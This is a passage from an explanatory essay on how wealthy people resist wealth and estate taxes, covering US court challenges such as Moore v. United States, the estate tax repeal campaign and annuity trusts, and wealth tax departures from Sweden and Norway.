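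If the Constitution allows Congress to tax income only once it is realised, for instance when someone receives a dividend or sells shares, then Congress cannot tax unrealised gains without apportioning the tax among the states. The idea goes back to *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920), in which the Court held that extra shares issued to existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings were not income. A broad win for the Moores would have protected most of technology founders' wealth from federal income tax until they sold it.

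That prospect attracted far more interest than the refund. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes regulation, helped to represent the couple. In *Eight Groups Support Supreme Court Consideration of Moore v. United States*, Watkins (2023), one of its lawyers, welcomed eight briefs asking the justices to take the case. The National Taxpayers Union (2023) argued in a brief that this tax could stand, but objected to the lower court's reasoning because it would permit a federal wealth tax. Jacobin's *Some Democrats Are Trying to Preemptively Outlaw a Billionaire Tax* (2023) reports that Saving America's Family Enterprises, which does not name its donors, hired Neal Katyal to argue against wealth taxes. Katyal had represented the Obama administration at the Supreme Court.

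The Moores were less passive investors than their case suggested. Charles Moore swore that they had never received a payment from the company. But *Constitutionality of wealth tax at issue in dispute over $15,000 bill* (Sherman, 2023) reports that he sat on its board for five years, and that the company paid for four of his trips to India and repaid a further investment of about $250,000 with 12 percent interest. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, was among the experts who suspected that lawyers had manufactured the case to target a billionaire tax.

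On June 20, 2024, the Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization” to Tax Income* (2024) explains the reasoning. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, found that the Indian company had realised the income and that Congress could treat a company's untaxed profits as belonging to its shareholders. He expressly left open whether Congress could tax "holdings, wealth, or net worth" or appreciation (unrealised gains).

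In the other opinions, four justices went further and wrote that income must be realised before Congress can tax it without apportionment. Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito agreed with the result, while Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented. Ketanji Brown Jackson took the opposite view on realisation. The Tax Policy Center notes that the remaining four, including Kavanaugh, took no position. On that bench, supporters of a tax on unrealised gains would have needed all four of those votes.

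A wealth tax raises a different question because it is not an income tax. Still, a justice who thinks the Constitution protects unrealised gains from unapportioned taxes will probably also reject an unapportioned tax on the shares themselves.

The case may influence Congress even without a ruling on wealth taxes. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, suggested that legislators could avoid constitutional challenges by basing future taxes on realisation. Legislators who did so would give up the taxes that matter most to founders before anyone had challenged them in court.

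### The scholars' dispute over a federal wealth tax

Bruce Ackerman's *Taxation and the Constitution* (1999) made an influential case that a wealth tax would be constitutional. He argued that the apportionment rule was part of the bargain over slavery, had no economic principle behind it, and should be read as narrowly as the *Hylton* justices had read it. One of those justices, William Paterson, had attended the Constitutional Convention. Dawn Johnsen and Walter Dellinger, two former Justice Department lawyers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Constitutionality of a National Wealth Tax* (2018). On this view, *Pollock* was a mistake, and the country recognized this by ratifying the Sixteenth Amendment.

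Erik Jensen, a tax scholar who has defended the apportionment rule since the 1990s, thinks the rule was meant to be inconvenient. If the framers wanted to limit Congress's power to tax property, the absurd rates that troubled Justice Chase are no reason to ignore it. The wording of the Sixteenth Amendment also supports this view, because its drafters could have abolished apportionment altogether but removed it only for incomes.

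Land is a particular problem for supporters of a federal wealth tax. Even the *Hylton* justices thought a tax on land was direct, and most proposals include real estate. Supporters can reply that a tax on a person's whole net worth is not a land tax just because the person owns some land. Congress could also exempt real estate, as California's measure did, but then rich taxpayers would have a good reason to buy more of it.

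Another possible defence is to call the tax an excise, a charge on doing something rather than owning something. Justice Jackson suggested that the tax in *Moore* might be valid on this basis, and Washington State's supreme court upheld the state's capital gains tax on similar reasoning. Proposition 40 described its tax as an excise on "the activity of sustaining excessive accumulations of wealth". This defence is weak for a wealth tax, because if keeping property counts as an activity, every property tax is an excise and the apportionment rule hardly applies to anything.

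Cutler doubts that technical arguments will settle the matter, because the term had no agreed original meaning. He argues that the justices have divided over political philosophy, with some wanting a national government with strong powers to tax and others wanting courts to protect individual property from majorities. These views have not always followed party lines, so knowing which president appointed each justice may not be enough to predict a future vote. But four of the nine justices in *Moore* were willing to limit Congress's taxing power when they could have avoided the issue. The legal case for a federal wealth tax is respectable, but it seems unlikely to succeed before a similar court.

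### Challenges to a state wealth tax

The apportionment rule binds only Congress, so a state can tax wealth without apportioning the tax by population. Proposition 40 would have faced other objections, and the next state to try such a tax will face most of them.

Opponents would probably have attacked the residency cutoff date as retroactive, because it fell ten months before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center points out that courts have upheld many backdated taxes. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to backdate a change to the estate tax by a little over a year, because Congress had a legitimate purpose and acted promptly. But the Court distinguished that change from a wholly new tax, and Proposition 40's tax was new. In the measure's favour, ten months is a short time, and it valued people's wealth on a date after the vote.

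Even a partial victory could have helped opponents a great deal, because a later residency date would have exempted anyone who moved away during the campaign.

The constitutional right to travel protects people who move from one state to another, and a billionaire who left in February could have argued that California was punishing him for going. The state would have answered that he owed the same as a billionaire who stayed. That answer is fairly strong as long as the tax applies to everyone who lived in the state on a single date, but it would be weaker for a tax that people still owed for years after they left.

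Proposition 40 assigned all of a resident's worldwide wealth to California for tax purposes unless the taxpayer successfully petitioned for a smaller share. The Hoover Institution argued that this conflicted with the Commerce Clause, which requires states to tax interstate activity fairly, and noted that the measure allowed for the possibility of courts holding its formula invalid. It also argued that a state cannot tax the overseas assets of foreign nationals more broadly than the federal government does.

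States have long taxed residents on shares in companies based elsewhere, so the objection is weaker for a founder's stock than for a factory in another state. In *Comptroller v. Wynne* (2015), the Supreme Court tested a Maryland income tax by asking whether people would pay more for earning money across state lines if every state had the same tax. Proposition 40 would probably have passed this test, since most people live in only one state on January 1.

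Individual taxpayers could also have disputed what they owed. The measure's formula valued a private business at its book value (the assets minus the debts recorded in its accounts) plus 7.5 times its average profits. The Hoover Institution warned that the result could exceed what the whole company was worth. Either side could have obtained an appraisal, but each appraisal would also have been open to dispute.

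The drafters tried to limit the delay with a built-in lawsuit, meant to produce a ruling from the California Supreme Court by November 1, 2027. The first payments were due in April 2027, so the state would have collected billions of dollars and then waited more than six months to learn whether it could keep them. Federal cases could have taken longer.

### What money adds when one plaintiff is enough

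A person with ten shares got the income tax struck down, and a couple challenging a $14,729 bill nearly got a tax on unrealised gains ruled out. The right to challenge a tax is formal power, which the law gives to anyone who owes the tax. A court that finds a wealth tax unconstitutional must strike it down however rich the plaintiff is. The apportionment rule is also entrenched, and no modern billionaire paid for that. The circularity problem therefore explains defeats in court less well than defeats in expensive campaigns, and limits on political donations would do little to prevent defeats in court.

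Few people would take a $14,729 dispute through three federal courts at their own expense, so someone else has to think the precedent is worth paying for. The free-rider problem hardly arises, because litigation costs far less than a $378 million ballot campaign, and a single rich donor or small think tank can pay for a case that protects every large fortune in the country.

Money also lets opponents look for a sympathetic plaintiff, pick a favourable court and arrange the facts, as Guthrie did with the trust companies. They can pay for legal scholarship and briefs that make a new theory look respectable. Supporters of a tax can do the same, but they usually have to wait for someone to sue before they can defend it in court.

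Federal law generally bars suits to stop the collection of a tax, so many taxpayers have to pay first and seek a refund, as the Moores did. This makes delaying a case less useful to them. Even so, a state may be afraid to spend money it might have to return, and a billionaire can afford to dispute a valuation for years.

Wealthy donors can also try to influence who becomes a judge. In 2021 the manufacturer Barre Seid gave his company, worth about $1.6 billion, to a trust run by Leonard Leo, who had advised President Trump on Supreme Court nominees. The gift came after Trump's three first-term appointments to the Court. A donor who helps to choose a justice also cannot rely on that justice's vote in a tax case. Trump's three appointees disagreed in *Moore*, where Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, Barrett accepted the result but rejected much of the reasoning, and Gorsuch dissented.

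## The US estate tax: weakened without being abolished

The United States already has one federal tax on whole fortunes that the courts accept, the estate tax. In *New York Trust Co. v. Eisner* (1921), the Supreme Court treated it as a tax on passing property to heirs rather than on owning it, so Congress does not have to apportion it among the states. Rich families who wanted to end the tax have therefore had to work through Congress. They have never won a lasting repeal, but Congress has weakened the tax considerably.

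From the start, the estate tax was meant partly to limit inherited fortunes. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt called for a progressive tax to stop the owners of enormous fortunes from leaving more than a certain amount to any one person. Congress created the estate tax ten years later, when it also needed money for the military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Estate and Gift Tax* (2025), Congress had taxed inheritances three times before to pay for wars or preparations for war, and had repealed each tax within eight years. The 1916 tax began with a top rate of 10 percent and has lasted more than a century.

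### How the tax shrank

An estate now owes 40 percent tax on its value above a $15 million exemption. Large lifetime gifts count towards the same exemption, while bequests to a spouse or a charity are tax-free. In the table, the 1976 share comes from the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, and the 2026 share comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Federal Estate Tax*. The other figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

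| Year | Top rate | Exemption per person | Share of deaths taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, before that year's reform | 77% | $60,000 | About 7% |
| 2001, before the phase-out | 55% | $675,000 | About 2% |
| 2008 | 45% | $2 million | 0.7% |
| 2010 | Tax lapsed | None needed | Only estates that opted in |
| 2011 | 35% | $5 million | About 0.2% |
| 2019 | 40% | $11.4 million | 0.07% |
| 2026 | 40% | $15 million | Under 0.1% |

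Not all of this decline is evidence of rich people's influence. Congress had left the exemption at $60,000 since 1942, and inflation had gradually brought in families who owned little more than a house and some savings, so raising the exemption in 1976 was easy to justify. The increases since 2001 are harder to defend on those grounds. The 2001 exemption of $675,000 is worth about $1.25 million in today's money, and the current exemption is twelve times that.

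A higher exemption also does very little for a billionaire. On a $10 billion estate, the $15 million exemption saves $6 million out of a tax bill of about $4 billion. Cutting the top rate from 55 percent to 40 percent saves $1.5 billion. The higher exemption mostly helped people with fortunes in the low millions, while the largest fortunes gained from lower rates and from trusts.

Estate tax revenue fell from 0.3 percent of national output in 2000 to 0.1 percent. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which supports a stronger estate tax, expects taxable estates to pay an average of 14.1 percent of their value in 2026. That is below the 40 percent tax rate partly because of the exemption. Minority discounts, which courts allow when a family splits an asset so that nobody has a controlling share, also lower the average. A 25 percent discount on a $1 billion holding saves the family $100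 million in tax.

### The families who paid for the repeal campaign

The campaign for repeal began in the early 1990s with a few political novices, some of them backed by very rich families. The legal scholar Michael Graetz recalls in *Debunking Myths About Wealth and Race* that Washington insiders first thought they were "a joke". *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Graetz and Shapiro, 2006) describes how they won over much of Congress within a decade. Patricia Soldano, an early organiser, managed money for wealthy families in California. Another early organiser, Jim Martin, ran a conservative pensioners' group and promoted the name "death tax", which makes a tax on one estate in fifty sound like a tax on everyone who dies.

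The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2006) and United for a Fair Economy, which campaigns against inequality, identified 18 families behind the effort against the estate tax. They included the Waltons, who owned about 40 percent of Walmart, and the Mars family of the confectionery company. In *Spending Millions to Save Billions*, the report on this research, Lincoln calculated that the families stood to save $71.6 billion and that the coalition against the tax had reported $490.3 million in lobbying since 1998.

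The $490.3 million lobbying figure must include spending on many other matters, because federal disclosure forms give a total for each client without dividing it by subject. But even if the families had paid all of it themselves to fight this one tax, they would have needed to raise the chance of permanent repeal by only 0.7 percentage points to come out ahead. Sergey Brin's donations against California's billionaire tax had almost the same threshold, assuming he was liable for it.

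The families stayed in the background while farmers and small businesses argued publicly against the tax. Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, called it the main reason that families had to break up farms, ranches and small firms, according to the teaching case *Repeal of the Estate Tax*. A 2005 advertisement in *The Seattle Times* claimed that the tax severely harmed businesses owned by women and minorities. The NewStandard reported that Frank Blethen, the owner of *The Seattle Times*, was on Public Citizen's list of families.

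Farm owners had some reason to worry, since land can be valuable without producing much cash. But the law already let them spread payments over 14 years and value their land at what it was worth for farming. When David Cay Johnston of *The New York Times* investigated in 2001, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which was campaigning for repeal, could not name one farm that a family had lost because of the tax. By 2023 only about 89 farm estates a year were likely to owe it.

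A higher exemption would have satisfied nearly all the farmers, but the 18 families would still have owed almost all of their tax. The organisers understood this and worked hard to keep the coalition committed to full repeal.

### Repeal for a single year

Congress passed a repeal in 2000, but President Clinton vetoed it. President George W. Bush signed another in June 2001. It raised the exemption and lowered the rate in steps, abolished the tax for 2010, and then restored the old rules in 2011. The whole law had to expire because a Senate budget rule required 60 votes to cut revenue beyond a ten-year limit, and Republicans did not have them.

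Dan Duncan, a Texan who had made his money in gas pipelines, died in March 2010 with a fortune of about $9 billion. Under the previous year's rules his estate could have owed roughly $4 billion. In December Congress brought the estate tax back, but let the heirs of people who had died in 2010 choose to owe none. Heirs who did so had to pay capital gains tax on much of the assets' growth during the dead person's lifetime if they sold them. Normally an heir is taxed only on growth after the death.

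Permanent repeal had come very close in June 2006, when senators voted 57 to 41 to move ahead with it, three votes short of the 60 needed. Claybrook (2006), in *Senate Rejects Misleading Lobbying Campaign of Moneyed Interests*, thanked the 41 opponents on behalf of Public Citizen. The 60-vote rule protected an existing tax from a majority that wanted to end it, although a similar supermajority rule in California helps people who want to stop new taxes.

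The repealers were still strong enough to get much of what they wanted later. In 2010 President Obama proposed a $3.5 million exemption and a 45 percent rate, and his party controlled both houses of Congress, but he signed a law with a $5 million exemption and a 35 percent rate. The rate rose to 40 percent in 2013. In 2017 House Republicans again tried to schedule a repeal, but the final law doubled the exemption instead, and the 2025 tax law set it at $15 million with no expiry date.

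### Whether voters disliked the tax anyway

The evidence suggests that much of the public needed little persuading from the 18 families to oppose a tax that almost nobody pays. In June 1982, a decade before the repeal campaign began, more than 60 percent of California's voters chose to abolish the state's inheritance and gift taxes.

The political scientist Larry Bartels, in *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005), analysed a 2002 national survey in which nearly 70 percent of people with an opinion favoured repealing the federal estate tax. About two-thirds favoured repeal even among the people with most reason to keep the tax, who had modest incomes, wanted more public spending, disliked growing inequality and thought the rich paid too little tax.

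Many people were badly mistaken about who paid the estate tax. The economist Joel Slemrod's *The Role of Misconceptions in Support for Regressive Tax Reform* (2006) used a 2003 survey in which about half of respondents believed that most families had to pay it. Those who believed this were more likely to want the tax abolished. In a 2017 poll cited in ITEP's *The Estate Tax is Irrelevant to More Than 99 Percent of Americans*, 63 percent still thought that it mainly affected poor and middle-class families.

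*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues including Emmanuel Saez, reports an experiment that gives better evidence that this matters. The researchers told some participants in an online survey how few estates pay the tax, which roughly doubled support for it. Similar information about inequality barely changed people's views on other taxes. The participants saw no opposing advertisements, though, and voters in a real campaign would.

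Voters have also kept an estate tax when they knew what it paid for. In November 2006, about 62 percent of Washington State's voters voted against repealing the state's estate tax, which funds education. Five months earlier, most US senators had voted to end the federal estate tax.

Graetz and Shapiro do not think propaganda was the main reason the federal campaign succeeded. Through the 1990s, conservatives were almost the only people in Washington making a moral argument about the tax, while its supporters relied on the fact that few people paid it. Money paid for the organisation that turned widespread but passive dislike of the tax into votes in Congress. The tax's many beneficiaries had no equivalent organisation, as Olson's theory of free riding predicts. The campaign is therefore good evidence that rich families can put a tax cut on the agenda, but weaker evidence that they can change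 public opinion.

### How an annuity trust works

The families who failed to abolish the tax could still avoid a great deal of it. One of the most useful methods is the grantor retained annuity trust, or GRAT, in which an owner gives away only the future growth of an asset. A two-year example with $100 million of shares works like this:

1. The owner puts the shares into a trust and keeps the right to a fixed payment each year. Whatever is left after two years will go to the owner's children.
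2. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) values the gift on the first day. It assumes that the assets will grow at an official interest rate, here 5 percent, and subtracts the value of the payments the owner will receive.
3. The owner sets the payments at $53.8 million a year. At 5 percent, two such payments are worth $100 million today, so the gift to the children is officially worth about nothing and no gift tax is due.
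4. The trust makes the payments, in shares if it has no cash. If the shares have grown faster than 5 percent, some are left over, and the children receive them tax-free.

If shares worth *V* grow at a rate *g* each year and the yearly payment is *A*, the children receive *V*(1 + *g*)² − *A*(2 + *g*), or nothing if that is negative.

| Yearly change in the share price | Left for the children | Estate tax avoided at 40% |
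|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rises by 5% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rises by 10% | $8 million | $3 million |
| Rises by 50% | $91 million | $36 million |
| Doubles | $239 million | $95 million |

If the price falls, the owner gets the shares back and can put them into a new trust, having wasted only the lawyers' fees. The method therefore works best for shares that might rise enormously, even if they might also collapse. The main risk is that the owner dies before the two years are up, since the shares then generally return to the taxable estate.

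The method depends on making the taxable gift almost zero, which the IRS tried to prevent. In April 1993 Audrey Walton, who had married into the Walmart family, put about $100 million of Walmart shares into each of two trusts, one for each daughter. Each trust was to pay her 49.35 percent of that sum in the first year and 59.22 percent in the second. If she died before the payments ended, the rest would go to her estate. The share price fell, the trusts ran out of shares, and her daughters received nothing.

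The IRS still demanded $4.5 million in gift tax. It valued each gift at $3.8 million because its rules did not let Walton count payments that might go to her estate as money she had kept. Judge Nims (2000) rejected this in *Audrey J. Walton v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, reasoning that a person cannot make a gift to her own estate, so Walton had kept the right to every payment. By her method, each gift was worth $6,195. The Tax Court declared the IRS rule invalid, and the agency announced in 2003 that it would accept the result, according to Riker Danzig's *IRS Accepts “Zero Value” Gift To GRAT* (2016).

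Congress had tried to stop this kind of avoidance with a 1990 law. People had been using trusts to undervalue gifts, so the law ignored whatever the giver kept when valuing the gift, unless it took an easily valued form, such as a fixed annuity. Lawyers then built the new trusts around the annuity. One of them, Richard Covey, who represented Walton, told Bloomberg in 2013 that such trusts might have cost the government more than $100 billion since 2000. His estimate is rough, but he had little reason to exaggerate the cost of a loophole he had helped to create.

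### Jensen Huang's trusts

In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia was on course to avoid about $8 billion in estate tax, mostly through annuity trusts. NVIDIA's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2016) records that he moved 3,078,820 shares in four equal lots in March 2016. They were worth $102 million at the share price of $33.10 on the day of the transfer.

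Nvidia has since split its stock twice, turning each of those shares into 40, so the original gift would be about 123 million shares today. A family trust dated February 2016 held 109 million in March 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026). If the trust received no other shares, nearly nine-tenths of what Huang put in stayed there for his heirs, because the price rose so fast that a few shares covered the payments. The *Times* valued the holding at more than $15 billion, which means about $6 billion less in estate tax.

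An older trust accounts for over $1 billion more. In 2012 Huang and his wife gave it shares worth about $7 million, and by 2024 those shares were worth more than $3 billion. Much of the rest comes from shares given to the couple's foundation. Those gifts are different because the heirs cannot spend the foundation's money and Congress deliberately exempts charitable gifts.

The projected $8 billion depends on the share price and the law when the couple die. It also leaves out the capital gains tax Huang's children could owe if they sold the shares. People who receive shares as a gift take on the giver's original purchase price for tax purposes, so nearly the whole value could be taxable. At the federal rate of 23.8 percent, the tax on $15 billion of shares would be about $3.6 billion, which would cancel more than half of the saving on the annuity trusts. The children can avoid this tax by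 not selling, and a trust can often be written to let the giver swap cash for the shares before dying.

For a tax meant to limit power, who controls the shares matters as much as who will inherit them. Huang and his wife are trustees of both family trusts and share voting power over all 140 million shares. They also sit on the board of the foundation, which holds another 59 million.

Like Huang, more than half of the 100 richest Americans had used annuity trusts or similar trusts, ProPublica reported in 2021. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has 72 percent of her reported shares in four such trusts.

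### Moving shares while they are cheap

Founders have an advantage over other rich people here because they own their shares before anyone else thinks the shares are worth much. Gift tax is based on the shares' value on the day they are given, and any later growth belongs to the heirs.

Anthropic's flotation gives an idea of the amounts. Cameron reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options with an average exercise price of $2.91. Companies normally set that price at the estimated value of a common share when they grant the option, so it is a fair guide to what early shares were worth for tax purposes. At $2.91 a share, today's $15 million exemption would cover an early gift of about 5.2 million shares, without an annuity trust. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth $428 million.

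Even a founder who waited until February 2026, when Anthropic's valuation implied very roughly $23 a share, could have passed a large sum to heirs. If the founder had put 10 million shares into a two-year annuity trust on the terms above, and the price stayed at $85, the trust would need about 2.9 million shares to make its payments. The other 7.1 million, worth around $600 million, would go to the heirs. The founder would have needed the company's permission to transfer the shares, but companies often allow transfers to family trusts.

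No report seems to have described such trusts being set up before the AI share sales of 2026, and coverage of Anthropic has focused on its founders' promises to give money away. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values their pledge of 80 percent at $112 billion at the offer price. If they keep it, they would have about $28 billion left in total, of which estate tax could take at most about $11 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and any gifts they make then will be valued at the market price.

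### Attempts to close the gaps

Obama's budgets repeatedly proposed requiring annuity trusts to last at least ten years. A longer term would make the owner more likely to die before the trust ended, and bad years for the shares would offset good ones. Later versions would also have required a taxable gift of at least a quarter of the assets when the trust was set up, so that a failed trust would cost the owner something. The House passed the ten-year rule in March 2010, but the Senate never did.

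In September 2021 a House committee went further and approved a bill that would have counted most new trusts of this kind as part of the owner's estate. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, but they dropped the provision within weeks. In 2016 the Treasury proposed rules to limit minority discounts, but it withdrew them the next year, under President Trump.

These defeats required no campaign like the one for repeal, because few voters have heard of annuity trusts and the people who use them needed only for Congress to leave the law unchanged.

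Enforcement has weakened as well. The IRS audited more than 20 percent of estate tax returns in the early 1990s and about 3 percent in 2020, according to the same *Times* investigation. In June 2025 the National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the agency, reported that the IRS had lost about a quarter of its staff since January. More auditors could catch families who undervalue a private company or claim too large a discount, but they could do nothing about an annuity trust that follows the rules.

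## Sweden and Norway: two responses to the threat of departure

American citizens owe estate tax wherever they live, so families who disliked it had to fight it in Washington. Scandinavian business owners could usually escape a wealth tax by emigrating, so threatening to leave was much more useful there. Sweden could, however, keep treating emigrants as residents for up to five years if they kept close economic ties. It exempted many of its largest business owners and later abolished the tax. Norway raised its tax in 2022, lost some of its richest taxpayers, and then made it more expensive to leave.

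### Sweden's exemptions for large owners

Sweden taxed wealth from 1911 to 2007. The top rate reached 4 percent in the 1980s, according to Sheild Johansson (2026) in *Sweden abolished its wealth tax 20 years ago*. But after the Second World War the tax never raised more than 0.4 percent of national output in a year, as Du Rietz and Henrekson (2014) calculate in *Swedish Wealth Taxation, 1911–2007*. This was partly because governments kept making allowances for businesses. From 1978 owners could declare unlisted firms at 30 percent of their book value, and from 1991 the business assets of those firms were fully exempt.

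In April 1997, Sweden's Social Democratic government proposed a new wealth tax law in *Ny förmögenhetsskattelagstiftning* (Regeringen, 1997). It kept a rate of 1.5 percent on wealth above 900,000 kronor, a little over $100,000 at the time. Shares on the stock exchange's main list, the A-list, were taxable, but shares on two lists for smaller companies were exempt. A "main owner" who held at least 25 percent of the votes, alone or with close relatives, could keep the exemption when a company moved up to the A-list, because the government feared that family firms would otherwise stay off it.

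The best-known threat to leave came from Stefan Persson, then the main owner of the clothing company H&M. FBUK Magazine's *What can we learn from Sweden’s abolition of IHT?* (2025) recounts that he came to a meeting of a family-business association with letters from foreign governments competing to offer him good tax terms. Swedish politicians responded by offering tax relief if H&M moved from the stock exchange's main list to a smaller one. This account appeared nearly thirty years later in a magazine for family firms, which have an interest in the lesson it draws.

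The common version, in which Sweden exempted main owners because of Persson, is also not quite right. The government refused to exempt all main owners, and its proposed clause covered only companies that had joined the A-list after 1991. H&M had been on the stock market since 1974 (Lindeberg, 2025, *H&M billionaire quietly moves brand toward private ownership*), so the clause would not have helped Persson if the company had stayed on its existing list. Moving H&M to a smaller list would have helped him, because the law exempted every share on it. He may well have won a concession, but probably through the exemption for small companies.

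The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, had called the line between the lists in that exemption fairly arbitrary, since a company on a smaller list could be worth more than most companies on the A-list. The government kept the line anyway, arguing that growing firms' need for capital mattered more than consistency in the tax system.

### A tax on the merely rich

Under the 1997 rules, a couple with 2 million kronor in the bank owed 16,500 kronor a year, while a founder with 2 billion kronor of shares in a qualifying company owed nothing on them.

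Meanwhile, the number of people paying the tax rose from 346,000 in 1991 to 713,000 in 1999, according to an official inquiry, Egendomsskattekommittén's *Förmögenhetsskatt* (2004). Share prices and official house values had risen faster than the threshold. Parliament then raised the threshold, and by 2002 the number had fallen to 263,000.

The inquiry warned that the tax would lose much of its legitimacy if it did not reduce inequality. The tax still fell mainly on the well-off, with the highest-income tenth of households paying about two-thirds of it. But the median bill was only 10,300 kronor, and many of the largest fortunes were outside the tax. A report from the Swedish think tank SNS (2005) concluded that, after so many exemptions, a lack of legitimacy was among the strongest arguments for abolishing the tax. Neither source measured public opinion, so they are better evidence of what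 experts thought of the tax than of why voters accepted its abolition.

A broader tax at a lower rate would have dealt with this problem. The finance ministry proposed one in 1990, but it met heavy criticism and no government introduced it. Parliament voted in 1991 to phase out the existing wealth tax, postponed this during the financial crisis of 1992, and kept the tax after the Social Democrats returned to power in 1994. The Social Democrats themselves abolished the inheritance tax a decade later. A centre-right coalition unexpectedly won the 2006 election and ended the wealth tax from January 2007.

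By then the tax raised only 0.16 percent of national output, so ending it cost the state little. Few of the people who benefited from the tax seem to have minded its abolition. Sheild Johansson interviewed pensioners in Stockholm's suburbs who said they had barely thought about the tax until it was gone. One remembered this as "a practical thing, not so political". Several now regret not having protested, though people's memories of what they thought twenty years ago are not very reliable.

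Odeberg and Österlund (2026) write in *Skatt på kapital* that Sweden still lacks an effective tax on large fortunes, and that the richest 1 percent pay a smaller share of their income in tax than people who earn less.

### Norway's increase and the moves to Switzerland

Norway has taxed wealth since 1892, and its tax applies to people with much less wealth. In 2023, 671,639 people paid it, about 12 percent of the population, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Norway’s lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025). The rate is 1 percent on net wealth between 1.76 million and 20.7 million kroner (about $174,000 to $2 million) and, since 2022, 1.1 percent above that. Shares count at 80 percent of their value and main homes at 25 percent. Norway has no equivalent of Sweden's exemption for large owners.

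Some of those owners left. The Taipei Times (2023) reported a newspaper's count that more than 30 very rich Norwegians moved abroad in 2022, more than in the previous 13 years combined. The Local reports that more than 100 of the wealthiest left between 2021 and 2023, most of them for Switzerland. Civita, a conservative Norwegian think tank, used a lower wealth threshold of 10 million kroner and counted 261 departures in 2022 and 254 in 2023, over twice the usual rate.

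The 515 people who left in two years are less than a tenth of 1 percent of everyone who pays the tax, but the loss is far more serious among the largest fortunes. Of the 400 richest Norwegians on a business magazine's list, 105 now live abroad or have passed their wealth to relatives who do. Not all of them left because of the 2022 increase, but a tax meant to limit the power of the very rich no longer reaches about a quarter of the people on the list.

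The most prominent of those who left was Kjell Inge Røkke, an industrialist with a fortune of 19.6 billion kroner ($1.8 billion), according to International Business Times' *More Than 30 Norwegian Billionaires Left Norway In 2022*. If all of it was in shares, he would have owed roughly 170 million kroner a year in Norwegian wealth tax at the current rates. He moved to Lugano, Switzerland, and wrote that it did not have the lowest taxes. Swiss cantons also tax wealth, and in 2002 these taxes raised about 1 percent of national output, twice the share that Norway's tax raised. But Switzerland does not tax capital gains as Norway does, and owners considering a move compare the whole tax system.

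Owners also complain that the wealth tax drains cash from their companies, an objection that applies even to those who can't leave. Many pay the tax with dividends, which Norway taxes at 37.84 percent, so paying 1 krone of wealth tax takes 1.61 kroner out of the company. An owner with no other source of cash has to withdraw about 1.4 percent of the company's value every year, which is hard on a young firm that makes no profit. Norway's statistics office found that entrepreneurs generally have enough cash to pay, but this is an average, and some founders may not.

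In *Curbing Tax Flight?*, Blandhol (2025) found that the share of affected households leaving Norway rose from 0.2 percent a year to more than 2 percent in the year of the reform. About 40 percent of the households that left owned firms, and those firms' revenues fell by an average of 12.6 percent compared with firms whose owners stayed. She estimates that the latest tax changes will reduce Norway's output by 1.3 percent in the long run.

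### Making it expensive to leave

Norway's government kept the tax and strengthened the exit tax. People who move abroad owe 37.8 percent of their unrealised gains above 3 million kroner. Until Parliament closed the loopholes in 2024, they could put off paying indefinitely, and many could expect never to pay.

A founder whose shares cost 10 million kroner and are now worth 1,010 million would owe an exit tax of about 377 million kroner on leaving Norway. Staying would cost about 8.9 million a year in wealth tax, so the exit tax equals more than forty years of wealth tax.

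That comparison exaggerates the deterrent for a founder who plans to sell the company, because selling in Norway would incur much the same capital gains tax. For this founder, the exit tax mainly removes the advantage of moving to Switzerland before the sale. It is a much bigger obstacle for someone who never intends to sell, as is often the case with founders who want to keep control of their company. But a young founder whose shares are still worth little would owe almost no exit tax, so a stricter tax gives ambitious people a reason to leave early. Someone who moves from California to Nevada owes no exit tax.

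The wealth tax was a defining issue in the election of September 2025, and owners who had moved abroad complained publicly that Norway had become hostile to business. Labour, which had raised the tax and tightened the exit rules, stayed in power, but the result was not a clear endorsement of the tax. In a poll taken just before the vote, a slight majority of Norwegians wanted to reduce it (23 percent) or abolish it (28 percent), while 39 percent wanted to keep or raise it. Many in that majority must have cared more about other issues or preferred Labour anyway.

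After the election, the government invited all parties to negotiate a tax reform over two years, on the condition that some form of wealth tax remains. The tax now raises revenue equal to 0.6 percent of national output, and that revenue has grown despite the departures.

### Measuring departures in Sweden and Denmark

The best evidence on how many wealthy people leave because of a wealth tax comes from *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025), published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2026. The paper uses Swedish registers to link nearly every resident's wealth, companies and moves in and out of the country.

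Their method relies on the surprise repeal of the tax in 2007. They compared households in the richest 2 percent, who had been fully exposed to the tax, with households below the richest 8 percent, who had not. Other changes in Sweden's economy should have affected both groups, so a change in the gap between them probably came from the repeal. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The researchers also had to predict households' wealth after 2007 because the state stopped collecting full records.

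After the repeal, wealthy people became about 30 percent less likely to leave, but few had been leaving before, so the change involved a small number of people. Raising the tax by one percentage point increases the share of wealthy people who leave each year by about 0.17 percentage points and lowers the share who arrive by about 0.05 points. These changes add up over the years until the country has about 2 percent fewer wealthy taxpayers. Denmark's 1989 tax cut and 1996 repeal had similar results.

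To find out what this does to the economy, the researchers followed companies whose owners had left. Employment in those companies fell by 33 percent and value added, the value a firm creates beyond what it buys in, by 34 percent. Most of the damage came from firms that closed, but other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of those, and few employees suffered lasting losses. The effect on the whole economy is roughly three numbers multiplied together:

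*share of wealthy people lost × fall in their firms' activity × their firms' share of the economy*

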